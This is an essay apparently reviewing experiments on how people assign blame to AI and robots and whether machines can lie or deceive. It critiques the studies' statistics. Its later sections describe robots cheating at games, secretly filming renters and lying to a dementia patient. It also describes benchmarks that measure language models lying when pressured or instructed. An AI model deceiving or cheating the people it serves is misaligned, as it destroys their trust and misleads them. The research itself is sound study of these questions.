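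Blaming an AI may also lead people to see more of a mind in it, which would produce the same correlation. So in the second study, with 163 people, Joo varied how the vaccine AI was described. Some participants read that it was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The others read about an AI without a name or hobbies. Participants saw more mind in the AI with the biography and blamed it more (p = 0.02).

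In the third study, 101 people judged an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. Participants again assigned the AI more responsibility when it had a name and a personality, but the evidence is weaker. Joo reports p = 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

Participants could blame an AI more without thinking it had much of a mind. Even with the biography, the average mind rating in the second study was only 3.0 out of 7. The biography may also have affected blame in other ways, because a man called Tay is easier to picture as a culprit than an unnamed program.

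Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between perceived mind and blame in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm. About 36 per cent assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one case. How much fault they assigned was barely related to how far they thought AI could plan and control itself (a correlation of 0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. But these jurors rated the AI systems they use in daily life, whereas Joo's participants rated the AI in the story, whose mind is the one that should matter. The jurors' comments suggest that some were considering how independently the AI had acted. One gave an AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted a firm's data without checking with anyone. Another gave it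 35 per cent because it could delete only what its deployer's settings allowed.

Carro and Lagnado found that independence had a large effect on blame in their story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 when the user ordered the hack, and at 74 when the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. The rating was no higher (73) when the AI also chose the goal, so blame rose at one step and then levelled off, as it did with the farm robot. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human for money and the human decided to hack the accounts, participants rated the human's blame at 94, about 20 points higher than the AI's for the same decision.

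The wording of an experiment also affects how people assign responsibility to robots. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven vignette experiments in which the actions of a robot or a human had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When O'Reilly and colleagues removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and participants gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear which one caused the reversal. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about every experiment in which the story tells people what a robot knows.

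The amount of mind people attribute to a robot cannot fully explain how much they blame it, because they sometimes blame a robot more than a human. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) gave 316 people a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more for not making it. They seem to have held the robot to a different standard, since they presumably did not see more mind in it than in the human.

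*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a follow-up by Malle and Scheutz, again found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. The robot's appearance can change this. According to a summary in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, participants who saw a picture of a humanoid robot blamed it more for acting, as they did a human, but they blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar judgments in Japan and the United States.

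*Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 people, used a rescue in which the agent had to act. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. The different standard for robots may therefore not be simply that they should save as many people as possible.

### Whether blaming the machine excuses people

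In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a dose in its first round of Covid vaccinations. The leadership apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo uses this case to illustrate how the people in charge might scapegoat a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* discusses an argument by the philosopher John Danaher, who warned that manufacturers and owners could do this deliberately. Scapegoating a machine works only if blaming it reduces the blame that people receive.

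Kneer and Stuart conclude that participants partly excused the company when it used a more sophisticated robot, and for this reason they advise caution about ascribing rich mental states to AI. But the effect on how much participants blamed the company was small and just missed significance (p = 0.055). The effects on judgments of the company's recklessness and the wrongness of its decision were significant and in the same direction, but neither is a measure of blame.

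Another explanation also fits all three. The questions about the company concerned its decision to have Jarvis manage the fields, and that decision is worse if the robot does not know what pollution is. Similarly, a farm that lets an untrained worker handle dangerous chemicals acts worse than one that gives the job to an expert, even if the expert then takes a reckless risk. Participants may therefore have judged the company more leniently when the robot understood pollution because the company had made a better choice, not because blame shifted to the robot. If blame did shift, then among participants who read the same version, those who blamed the robot more should have blamed the company less. Kneer and Stuart do not report whether they did.

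Joo's results on the company depend on how participants recorded their answers. In the first and third studies, participants divided responsibility into shares that had to total 100 per cent, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. In the first, each extra point on the mind scale went with about 3 percentage points less responsibility for the company. In the third, the company's share also fell when the AI had a personality (p = 0.045, again one-tailed). In the second study, participants rated each party separately, and the company's blame did not fall significantly. If anything, blame for the other parties tended to rise when the AI's did. Joo presents the findings as early evidence of scapegoating and urges caution, noting that the AI received less blame than the company throughout.

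Separate ratings are therefore more useful evidence. In the *Responsibility Gaps* experiment, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human (effect size 0.08), and they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two cases, so participants apparently shifted some responsibility from the machine to the general. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, also found that blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines.

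*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) seems to contradict this, because people who blamed an AI system also blamed its developers more. But both results can be true. Some people blame everyone more harshly, so those who blame the machine most may also blame the developers most. The same people might still blame the developers less if they read a story in which the machine was more at fault. To show that blame shifts from humans to the machine, researchers need to vary the machine's part in the harm and compare how much people blame the humans.

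Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. If they had thought of the AI's fault as really the company's, they should have given the AI's entire share to the company.

When jurors divided the fault without the AI, its share often did not all go to the company. One juror first gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the same juror raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, but lowered the company's to 30. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Some of this happens because people scale up the remaining shares to reach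 100 per cent. Under a stricter test that allows for such scaling, fault still moved towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers.

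## Whether a robot can lie

Ken, the robot receptionist, told a guest that the manager was not in the hotel. The statement caused no physical or financial harm, but calling it a lie still attributes a mental state to Ken, because a receptionist who believed the manager had gone out would only have been mistaken.

### What makes something a lie

In *Prototype Semantics* (1981), the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a typical lie meets three conditions:

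- Falsity: what the speaker says is false.
- Untruthfulness: the speaker believes that it is false.
- Intention to deceive: the speaker means to deceive the person addressed.

They treated lying as a prototype concept, one with better and worse examples, just as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. To test this, they had people judge all eight combinations in which a speaker meets or fails each of the three conditions. According to Kneer, untruthfulness best predicted whether people called something a lie, and falsity was the weakest predictor.

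Many philosophers want a strict definition instead of a prototype, but they too check their definitions against what ordinary speakers say. Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, give two reasons for this. People tell and hear lies every day, so their intuitions about lying are probably reliable. And when philosophers argue about whether lying is wrong, they mean lying as people ordinarily understand it.

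### Lies that turn out to be true

Suppose the manager has left to run errands without telling Ken. Ken still thinks she is in her office and still says that she is not in the hotel, so his statement is true by accident. On what philosophers call the objective view, Ken has not lied, because a lie must be false. He has lied on the subjective view, since the speaker only has to believe the statement is false.

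Most of the evidence from English-speaking adults favours the subjective view, though Kneer cites one study, by Turri and Turri, that supports the objective view. In Coleman and Kay's experiment, a speaker said something true while believing it false and intending to deceive, and 70 per cent of participants said the speaker was lying. The other 30 per cent did not, so some people's judgements also depend on whether the statement is actually false.

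Some of the disagreement may come from the answer options researchers give participants. Someone who thinks that Ken tried to lie but failed has no good way to answer a yes-or-no question about whether he lied. Viebahn and colleagues addressed a similar problem in their study of questions such as "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", asked by someone who knows that John doesn't own one. Some philosophers hold that such questions can mislead but cannot be lies. Participants called them lies, even when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead.

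### Lies that fool nobody

Bald-faced lies, which speakers tell to people who already know the truth, are a problem for the third condition. In Kneer's example, Sally is married and is having an affair with Sue, the secretary. Everyone at the office knows this, and Sally knows that they know. As she leaves the Christmas party with Sue, Sally says that she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. She says something she believes to be false, but she can hardly hope to deceive anyone.

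If this is a lie, people can lie without intending to deceive. Some philosophers accept this and leave out the third condition. Andreas Stokke's definition, as Viebahn and colleagues report it, requires only that the speaker says something, proposes to make it common ground (roughly, something everyone in the conversation will take as given) and believes it to be false. Sally can arguably meet these conditions in front of colleagues who know that what she says is false. Other philosophers deny that Sally is lying, or argue that she does intend to deceive.

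*Lies, damned lies, and statistics* reports experiments that asked ordinary speakers about bald-faced lies because theorists could not agree about them. According to Kneer's summary of the research, most people count bald-faced lies as lies but also say that the speaker intends to deceive. Bald-faced lies therefore separate lying from the intent to deceive less neatly in ordinary judgment than in philosophical argument.

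### Which conditions a robot might fail

Falsity is the least contentious condition for a machine. A talking clock that runs an hour slow already meets it.

Untruthfulness is harder, because the robot needs something like a belief that conflicts with what it says. Kneer argues that this is no great obstacle, since an artificial agent can hold information and represent a claim as true or false, even if some people would hesitate to call this believing. An intention to deceive also requires something like a desire, and Kneer thinks goals might fill that role. In the 2020 preprint of the study, Kneer wrote that the central question is whether such quasi-beliefs, quasi-desires and quasi-intentions are enough for lying.

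An experiment on human judgment tests only whether participants are willing to attribute these states to the robot, not whether it has them. There was some reason to expect that they would refuse to attribute the intention. Readers of the fertilizer story mostly denied that the robot wanted to pollute. In Mikalonytė and Kneer's study, the people who judged AI paintings were unwilling to attribute to the AI an artistic intention, or even the belief that it was making a painting.

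### The receptionist experiment

Kneer preregistered the study, putting the plan on record before collecting the data, and recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Excluding people who failed an attention check or a comprehension question, spent less than ten seconds on the main task, or were not native English speakers left 333 participants.

Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. In one ending the manager, Mary, was in her office, so Ken's statement was false. In the other she had just left for town without Ken's knowledge, so the statement was true. Each participant read one of the four versions and then answered five questions:

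1. Did Ken lie?
2. Did Ken intend to deceive the guest?
3. Did Ken actually deceive the guest?
4. Was Ken's statement true or false?
5. How much blame does Ken deserve, from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot)?

The fourth question was the comprehension check. The table gives the percentage of participants who answered yes to each of the first three.

| Ken... | Human, false | Robot, false | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
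|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92 | 92 | 75 | 64 |
| intended to deceive | 83 | 85 | 97 | 78 |
| actually deceived | 98 | 97 | 16 | 18 |

Most participants therefore said Ken had lied in every version, including the one in which a robot said something true. They also distinguished between lying and deceiving. When Mary had gone to town, few thought the guest had been deceived, but most still thought Ken had lied.

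The comprehension question may have affected these figures. Kneer assigned participants to the versions at random, yet the final sample contains 190 people who read a false statement and only 143 who read a true one. Far more readers of the accidentally true versions must have been left out of the final sample, most likely because they answered "false" to the fourth question. Some had probably misread the story, but others may have judged the statement by what Ken believed, and we would expect those people to call it a lie. This makes comparisons between true and false statements less reliable. The comparison between human and robot is less affected because the losses were similar for both.

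### Working out the missing percentages

Kneer reports percentages for the answers about lying but shows the answers about deception only in a graph. Readers can calculate the deception percentages from the paper's logistic regressions, which model the odds of answering "no".

For the question about intention, the baseline is the robot that makes a false statement. Its odds are 0.179, or about 18 people who said no for every 100 who said yes. The other figures in the regression multiply these odds: by 1.169 if Ken is human, by 1.537 if the statement is true, and by a further 0.093 if both apply. For a human whose statement was accidentally true, this gives:

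odds of "no" = 0.179 × 1.169 × 1.537 × 0.093 ≈ 0.030

share of "no" = 0.030 ÷ (1 + 0.030) ≈ 0.029

So about 3 per cent said no and 97 per cent said yes. The other percentages can be worked out the same way. Two of them match figures given in a footnote in the preprint, 0.83 for the human who made a false statement and 0.78 for the robot that made a true one.

The standard errors in the paper imply that about 69 people judged the human in the accidentally true version and about 74 judged the robot. Only two people denied that the human had intended to deceive the guest, while 16 denied that the robot had.

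This is the one clear difference between human and robot in the experiment (p < 0.001). It is odd because Ken has exactly the same thoughts whether or not Mary has gone to town, so the ending should not affect what he intended. The share rose from 83 to 97 per cent for the human, while for the robot it went from 85 to 78 per cent, which was not a significant change (p = 0.289). The gap therefore comes mainly from the rise for the human, and only partly, if at all, from the fall for the robot.

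The ending pointed out that Ken did not know Mary had left. This may have drawn attention to what Ken believed, and readers may have taken it as a stronger cue about a person than about a machine. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Whether people apply the concept in the same way

Kneer concludes that, in the context studied, people apply the concept of lying to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to humans. In the preprint, Kneer did not limit this claim to that context.

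There is good evidence that participants judged a plain false statement similarly in the two cases. In each, 92 per cent said that Ken lied. The margin of error on the difference was about 8 points, so a larger difference is unlikely. The shares who said that he intended to deceive were also close.

When the statement was accidentally true, the direct comparison shows that people did not ascribe an intention to deceive equally to the robot and the human. Kneer's claim that people ascribe such intentions equally to both is therefore too strong for this case. The claim rests partly on a regression that showed no main effect of agent type (p = 0.692). But when a regression of this kind includes an interaction, the result for agent type compares human and robot only in the baseline condition, which here is the false statement, so it cannot show that people treated the two alike when the statement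 was true. A separate test of the false statements alone gave almost the same result (p = 0.691).

It is less clear whether people were also more reluctant to say that the robot lied. In the sample, 75 per cent said the human lied and 64 per cent said the robot did. Given the margin of error, the true share for the robot could be anywhere from about 26 points lower than for the human to about 4 points higher. The preprint called the difference "just about significant" (p = 0.038), but the published paper calls it non-significant (p = 0.125).

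The preprint and the published paper use the same data but different tests. In the preprint, Kneer tested whether the robot's 64 per cent differed from a fixed 75 per cent, as though the human share were known exactly, when it was an estimate from about 69 people. The published test is better because it allows for the uncertainty in both figures, but it does not show that the shares are equal. Kneer suggests that any gap in judgements of lying probably reflects the gap in judgements of intention, which seems plausible.

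### Blame for the lie

Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human (p = 0.599). They blamed both more when the statement was false (F(1, 329) = 16.52, p < 0.001), so a receptionist who tried to deceive a guest but accidentally told the truth was blamed less than one whose statement was false. Whether the statement was false accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in blame.

A lucky outcome reduced blame about as much for the robot as for the human (p = 0.916 for the difference). The inverse outcome effect did not appear, since the worse outcome increased the robot's blame. But Stuart and Kneer tied that effect to serious harm, and a guest who fails to see a manager has not been seriously harmed. The result therefore rules out neither their explanation nor the possibility that the original effect was a fluke.

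Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes. If so, an accidentally true statement should have softened judgments of the robot more than judgments of the human, because the intention was harmful but the outcome was not. The blame ratings do not fit this prediction, although the intention ratings might seem to.

Kneer also worries that if people blame robots for lying, they may excuse the humans who use robots for deceptive marketing or political smears. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because participants rated only Ken. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a study of several kinds of robot deception, let participants say whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

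### What the story left readers to infer

The story describes what Ken thinks but doesn't mention any intention to deceive. Participants had to infer that intention, so their answers about it are more informative than the ratings of what the farm robot knew. The inference is easy, though, because people who tell a stranger something they think is false usually want the stranger to believe it.

Not everyone drew the inference. When the statement was false, 7 to 9 per cent more participants said that Ken lied than said that he intended to deceive. A reviewer, whom Kneer credits, suggested that these participants saw an indifferent lie, told by a speaker who does not care whether anyone believes it. Ken may just have wanted the guest to go away. On this reading, some people think that a robot, like a human, can lie without meeting the third condition. Confirming this would require a story in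 which the robot clearly has no hope of being believed, such as a robot version of Sally's announcement.

Kneer tested a single story on an online sample from one country. The lie was mild, a receptionist's excuse to spare a busy manager an interruption, and people might judge a robot differently if it lied to sell something or to cover up its own mistake. Kneer calls for studies with other scenarios, pictures of different robots, and physical robots that actually deceive people.

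### Children who doubt that a robot lies

Children seem more reluctant than the adults in Kneer's experiment to say that a robot lied. Another paper titled *Can a robot lie?* (Peretti, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) compared how five- and six-year-olds judged a human and NAO, a small humanoid robot. In the videos, a character spreads jam on a slice of bread, and a cockroach crawls over it. The character either sees the cockroach or has their back turned, and then tells someone that the bread is good to eat. The children had to say whether the character lied or made a mistake.

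In a study by Peretti and colleagues, children were reluctant to say that a robot had lied, and they found its behaviour more acceptable than a human's. Peretti and colleagues suggest that children can attribute the robot's actions to its programmer, but they also conclude that children see the robot as an intentional agent. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because if the programmer is behind the false statement, the intention to deceive seems to belong to the programmer.

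Differences between the studies, rather than age, may explain why the adults were more willing than the children to call a robot a liar. The children watched a video and had to infer that the robot had noticed the cockroach, whereas the adults read what Ken was thinking. The children could also choose "mistake", an answer that appeals to anyone who thinks of robots as machines that go wrong. Adults might choose it too if researchers offered it.

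### Lying and language models

Kneer's study appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT made talking to a machine an everyday experience. People have since had plenty of practice judging false statements from machines, but few researchers have asked them whether those statements are lies. As of 2026, no one seems to have closely replicated the receptionist experiment with a chatbot.

The closest studies did not test what people count as lying by a robot. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied how people perceive false or misleading output from language models, and classed such output as deceptive behaviour even when it was merely inaccurate. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, showed 137 Koreans a cartoon in which a chatbot called Allen tells a white lie about a gift it did not want. They used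 the cartoon to measure whether people implicitly treat a chatbot as having a mind. When they asked directly whether Allen could think or feel, the average rating was only 2.9 out of 7.

Computer scientists, meanwhile, have had to decide for themselves what a language model's lie is, and they have made different choices about the three conditions:

- *Did you lie?* (2026) tests methods for detecting lies by AI systems. It defines a lie as a statement that the assistant believes to be false when making it, so a true statement can be a lie. This is the subjective view, with no mention of an intention to deceive.
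- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also bases lying on belief and treats an intention to mislead as an optional extra. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives when nothing is pushing it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent.
- *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly, after the researchers have told it to lie or given it a reason to. The intention is part of the set-up, and an answer that comes out true does not count as a lie.
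- *Truthful AI* (2021) leaves belief out. It defines a lie as a false statement that is selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true.

If Mary has gone to town, Ken lies by the definition in *Did you lie?* but not by the one in *Truthful AI*. Even if she is in her office, the *Truthful AI* definition may not apply, because the excuse benefits Mary rather than Ken. Most of Kneer's participants would agree with *Did you lie?*.

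Some philosophers argue that a chatbot's false statements are not lies, because the chatbot never believed them to be false. Hicks and colleagues, whose argument PsyPost summarises, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar knows the truth and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. They put ChatGPT in the second group. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* adds that a chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

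This argument is about how chatbots work, and ordinary users may not agree with it. It also fits some cases better than others. A chatbot that invents a book title may have no information that contradicts it, but a model that answers correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly under pressure looks more like Ken.

To find out how users judge such cases, researchers could replace the sentence about what Ken thinks with evidence that a user might see, such as the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The instructions for an AI judge in *Did you lie?* list this reasoning, and any conflict between it and the answer, as evidence of what the model believes. Participants could read a chatbot's answer with or without the reasoning and then say whether the chatbot had lied, been mistaken or done neither.

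## Deception by robots and chatbots beyond the plain lie

Ken misled a guest by saying something false, and readers knew what he was thinking when he said it. Machines can also mislead people by what they do or how they seem, and those people cannot read the machines' thoughts.

A machine misleads someone when its behaviour gives them a false belief, even if they never find out. They may later judge that the machine deceived them, and may also think it did so intentionally. Only this second judgment attributes an intention to the machine. For example, a shopper who opens a half-empty cereal box may call the packaging deceptive, but any intention they suspect is the manufacturer's.

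People can also fail to notice that a robot is deceiving them. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), describes an experiment by Vázquez and colleagues in which 24 students played a whack-a-mole game and a robot announced the winners. In one mode, the robot secretly gave the win to whichever of the quicker players had lost most often. Players struggled to tell this mode from the honest one. Those who were more suspicious also tended to agree more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning, so being suspicious did not necessarily mean suspecting a trick.

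### Three kinds of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of deception by robots. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) tested how people see all three.

- External state deception misrepresents or leaves out something about the world outside the robot. Ken's false statement about the manager is an example.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or internal state that the robot has, such as the ability to film people.
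- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or internal state that the robot lacks, as when a robot that feels nothing complains of pain.

Hidden and superficial state deception both rely on a difference between what a robot seems to be and what it is. People expect a housekeeping robot to do what a housekeeper does, which doesn't normally include filming guests.

Researchers disagree about whether a robot that displays emotions it lacks is deceiving anyone. Some argue that these displays leave people open to manipulation. Others see no deception if the robot shows emotions consistently and in suitable situations, and if its design gives people a fair idea of what it can do.

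According to Esposito and colleagues, Sætra objects to separating hidden from superficial states because people infer one from the other. Someone who sees a robot wince may conclude that something is going on inside it. Sætra prefers to start from the person being deceived. In full deception, that person believes the robot is something other than a machine. In partial deception, they know it is a machine but still react to it as if it were alive. Questionnaires could miss partial deception, because people in this state could sincerely answer that the robot had not fooled them.

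### A lie, a hidden camera and a complaint

Rosero and colleagues recruited 507 people through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and kept 498 after excluding those who gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. Each participant read one of three stories:

- Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks the medical robot in her home when her husband will be back. The robot knows that he died about three years ago, but tells her he will be home soon.
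- Alex rents a holiday house in an area where there have been several robberies. The house has a robot housekeeper that seems only to clean. It also records video as it works, including when Alex is there.
- Anita works in a home goods store where researchers have introduced a robot to study how the staff adjust to it. While the two are carrying a couch, the robot says that it will be sore tomorrow, though it has no feelings. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.

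Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100, said whether the behaviour was deceptive, and rated how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100. They then answered open questions about how they would justify what the robot did and whether anyone else had been deceptive.

| | Lie to Maria | Filming of Alex | Complaint to Anita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
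| Said it was not deceptive | 22% | 7% | 22% |
| Average deceptiveness rating | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Average approval | +23 | −75 | −39 |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it could not be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Said nobody else was deceptive | 79% | 20% | 75% |

Participants rated the robot's lie to Maria about as deceptive as its complaint to Anita, but their approval differed by 62 points. The story people read explained 35 per cent of the variation in approval but only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings of deceptiveness. So people can judge that a robot is deceiving someone without condemning the deception, much as they do with white lies between humans.

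The justifications help explain the difference. For the lie to Maria, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. For the filming, 23 mentioned robberies or safety, and 15 thought the video might be used to check the cleaning. Nearly everyone who justified the complaint to Anita said the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers.

Rosero and colleagues expected more people to be unsure whether the complaint was deceptive, since experts argue about such cases. But 20 to 23 per cent were unsure about each of the three stories. The team suggests that feigned feelings may divide the public less than they divide researchers. This doesn't quite follow, because people can be divided while each is sure of their own answer, and 22 per cent said outright that the complaint was not deceptive. Answers about the lie to Maria were split in almost the same way, so the disagreement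 was not specific to robots that pretend to have feelings.

Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differ in other ways. The lie spares Maria distress, whereas the complaint leaves another worker carrying the couch. People might judge a robot differently if it lied about the outside world to avoid work, or pretended to be cheerful to comfort a patient.

In a study by Winkle and colleagues, which Esposito and colleagues summarise, an exercise robot said it was excited to work with people or claimed to share their exercise preferences. Most participants thought the robot was not deceptive, or was deceptive but acceptable. Those who saw no deception often pointed out that it was a machine. People did more voluntary repetitions with the robots that made these remarks than with one that did not. This is some evidence that the pretence, or at least the friendlier conversation,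 affected what people did whether or not they called it deceptive.

### Whose intention it was

The three-story study had no question about whether the robot meant to deceive. In many of the justifications, participants attributed an aim to it, such as sparing Maria pain or bonding with Anita. But someone asked to justify a robot's behavior will naturally look for an aim, so these answers may not show what people would have thought unprompted.

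Other participants answered that the robot was only following its programming, or that robots can't deceive. Fourteen people said this about the lie to Maria, 25 about the filming and 46 about the complaint. Participants who read about Anita may have been more likely to see the robot as a machine because the story said it had no feelings.

About 80 per cent of those who read about Alex named someone when asked who else had been deceptive. The owner or manager of the house was the choice of 111 participants, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. Yet Rosero and colleagues say in the abstract that people saw this deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot. Participants seem to have looked for someone with a reason to film Alex, most obviously the host. The other stories have no such obvious suspect, and 36 people named a programmer or developer in Maria's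 case and 21 in Anita's, while 17 named Anita or her co-workers.

Participants rated the robot in Alex's case the most deceptive of the three, although some may have been rating the whole arrangement. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people may see the robot in such a case as a vessel for someone else's deception, but then we might expect them to find the robot itself less deceptive. The researchers also asked participants whether anyone *else* was deceptive, so those who named the owner did not necessarily excuse the robot.

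People who thought of the robot as a programmed machine did not always accuse its makers. Among participants who mentioned programming, 62 per cent of those who read about Anita and 43 per cent of those who read about Maria (only about six people) named no other deceiver. Perhaps they thought that nobody had deceived anyone, or that the programmers could not have foreseen what the robot would say.

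Esposito and colleagues take a firmer position, arguing that a robot can't technically deceive because it is only an instrument of deception, and that the humans who develop it are solely responsible for the consequences. This is a claim about what deception is and who should answer for it, so experiments on ordinary judgment cannot refute it. When most people call a robot's behaviour deceptive, they aren't clearly rejecting the claim either, since they might mean that it is deceptive in the way that packaging is. To find out what they mean, researchers would need to ask separately whether the robot, its owner and its programmers intended the person to form a false belief.

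### Robots that cheat

Esposito and colleagues looked for experiments in which robots deceived the participants themselves, rather than a character in a story. They found 16, published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants in total. More than half of the participants came from one study, and the smallest studies had only 14 each. The experiments measured such different things that the reviewers did not combine the results in a meta-analysis. Deception tended to reduce trust, but it often made games more engaging.

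In one of the earliest studies, *No Fair!!* by Short, Hart and colleagues (2010), 73 university students played rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, explain that the game lasted 20 rounds. Nico followed the rules with some students and cheated on three rounds with others, in one of two ways. In the verbal version, it lost the round but announced that it had won. In the action version, it changed its hand to the winning gesture before announcing that it had won.

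Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual. Those who had seen the gesture change called it cheating and tended to use active verbs that presented the robot as acting deliberately. Those who had heard only the false announcement tended to call it a mistake and used passive verbs. The students also judged Nico's character more harshly when it changed its gesture. But Terada and Ito (2011) report in *HAI for Deceiving People* that students attributed mental states to the robot more in both cheating conditions than in the fair game.

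The false announcement resembles Ken's statement, which most of Kneer's readers called a lie, but those readers knew what Ken believed. Nobody told the students whether Nico knew it had lost, and it is easy to imagine a robot misreading a hand gesture. A misreading is a much less plausible explanation when a robot looks at your hand and then changes its own to beat it. People may therefore be less ready to accuse real robots of lying than the story of Ken suggests, at least when a technical fault would explain the same words.

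The robot that changed its gesture also moved more than the others, and movement alone might make a robot seem more like an agent. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, tested this with 83 participants. Their robot changed its gesture in every condition, but the change had different results:

- from losing to winning
- from winning to losing
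- from winning to a tie
- from losing to a tie.

Participants were more likely to report the change when the robot turned a loss into a win. They were also far more likely to protest aloud, and they rated the robot as less fair and honest. The robot changed its gesture in all four conditions, so the extra movement cannot explain these differences.

Litoiu and colleagues take this as evidence that people have a "cheating detector", a special sensitivity to others who gain at their expense. A simpler explanation is that people pay attention when they lose something, whatever the cause. Another, based on the intentional stance, is that cheating to win makes sense for a robot that wants to win, while throwing away a winning hand makes sense only if the robot wants something less obvious, such as to be kind. People can also notice a change and protest about it without attributing an intention,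 as they do with vending machines.

The protests can be serious when more is at stake. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which 40 students did a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. A robot called Robovie misreported how many items they had found, which cost them the prize. Most students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65 per cent said it was at least somewhat morally accountable for lying, though they judged it less accountable than a human and more accountable than a vending machine.

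Like Nico's announcement, this was a false statement about a score, but here many students treated it as a lie. The prize or the arguments may have made the difference, since a robot that sticks to a false count after someone corrects it looks less like one that has miscounted. It may also matter that the students gave their views on whether Robovie was accountable *for lying*, whereas Nico's opponents had to find their own word for what it did.

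### Feeling outwitted

In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, Terada and Ito (2011) had people play Darumasan ga Koronda with a robot. In this Japanese children's game, similar to Red Light, Green Light, one player faces away and chants a phrase while the others creep closer, then turns round to catch anyone still moving. The robot at first hid its abilities by seeming unintelligent and unable to chant or move quickly. When it unexpectedly did so, players felt that it had deceived them.

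Esposito and colleagues summarise a 2010 report in which Terada and Ito tried the same kind of trick on 20 participants. This was hidden state deception and required no false statement. After the robot suddenly sped up, people agreed more strongly that it had outwitted them and found its movements less predictable.

Terada and Ito argue that when people feel deceived by a robot, this is evidence that they have attributed an intention to it. Suppose a customer pays for something that never arrives. The customer can suspect fraud or a failure in the payment or delivery system, but only fraud involves an intention to mislead. Similarly, someone who takes the design stance towards a robot will treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, or as a sign that they had misunderstood how it works. On this argument, a person who feels deceived has gone beyond the design stance.

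I think the argument shows that such a person suspects an intention somewhere, but not that they attribute it to the robot. Terada and Ito themselves say that people who take the design stance also have purposes in mind, those of the designer or user. A player who feels outwitted might be thinking of a clever programmer. The 2010 experiment could not separate these possibilities, because its questionnaire was about whether *the robot* had outwitted people.

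Terada and Ito also propose that surprise prompts people to attribute intentions, though they knew of no study at the time that had tested this directly. The other games suggest that surprise is not enough, since Nico's false announcements also surprised people, who mostly attributed them to error. People seem to see an intention more easily when the surprising behaviour helps the robot towards an obvious goal. In a study of 78 people by de Oliveira and colleagues, which Esposito and colleagues describe, players agreed more that a robot "wanted to win" when it used misleading movements. But winning is the point of a game and bluffing is often part of it, so players may attribute these goals to a robot more readily than they would in a hospital or a shop.

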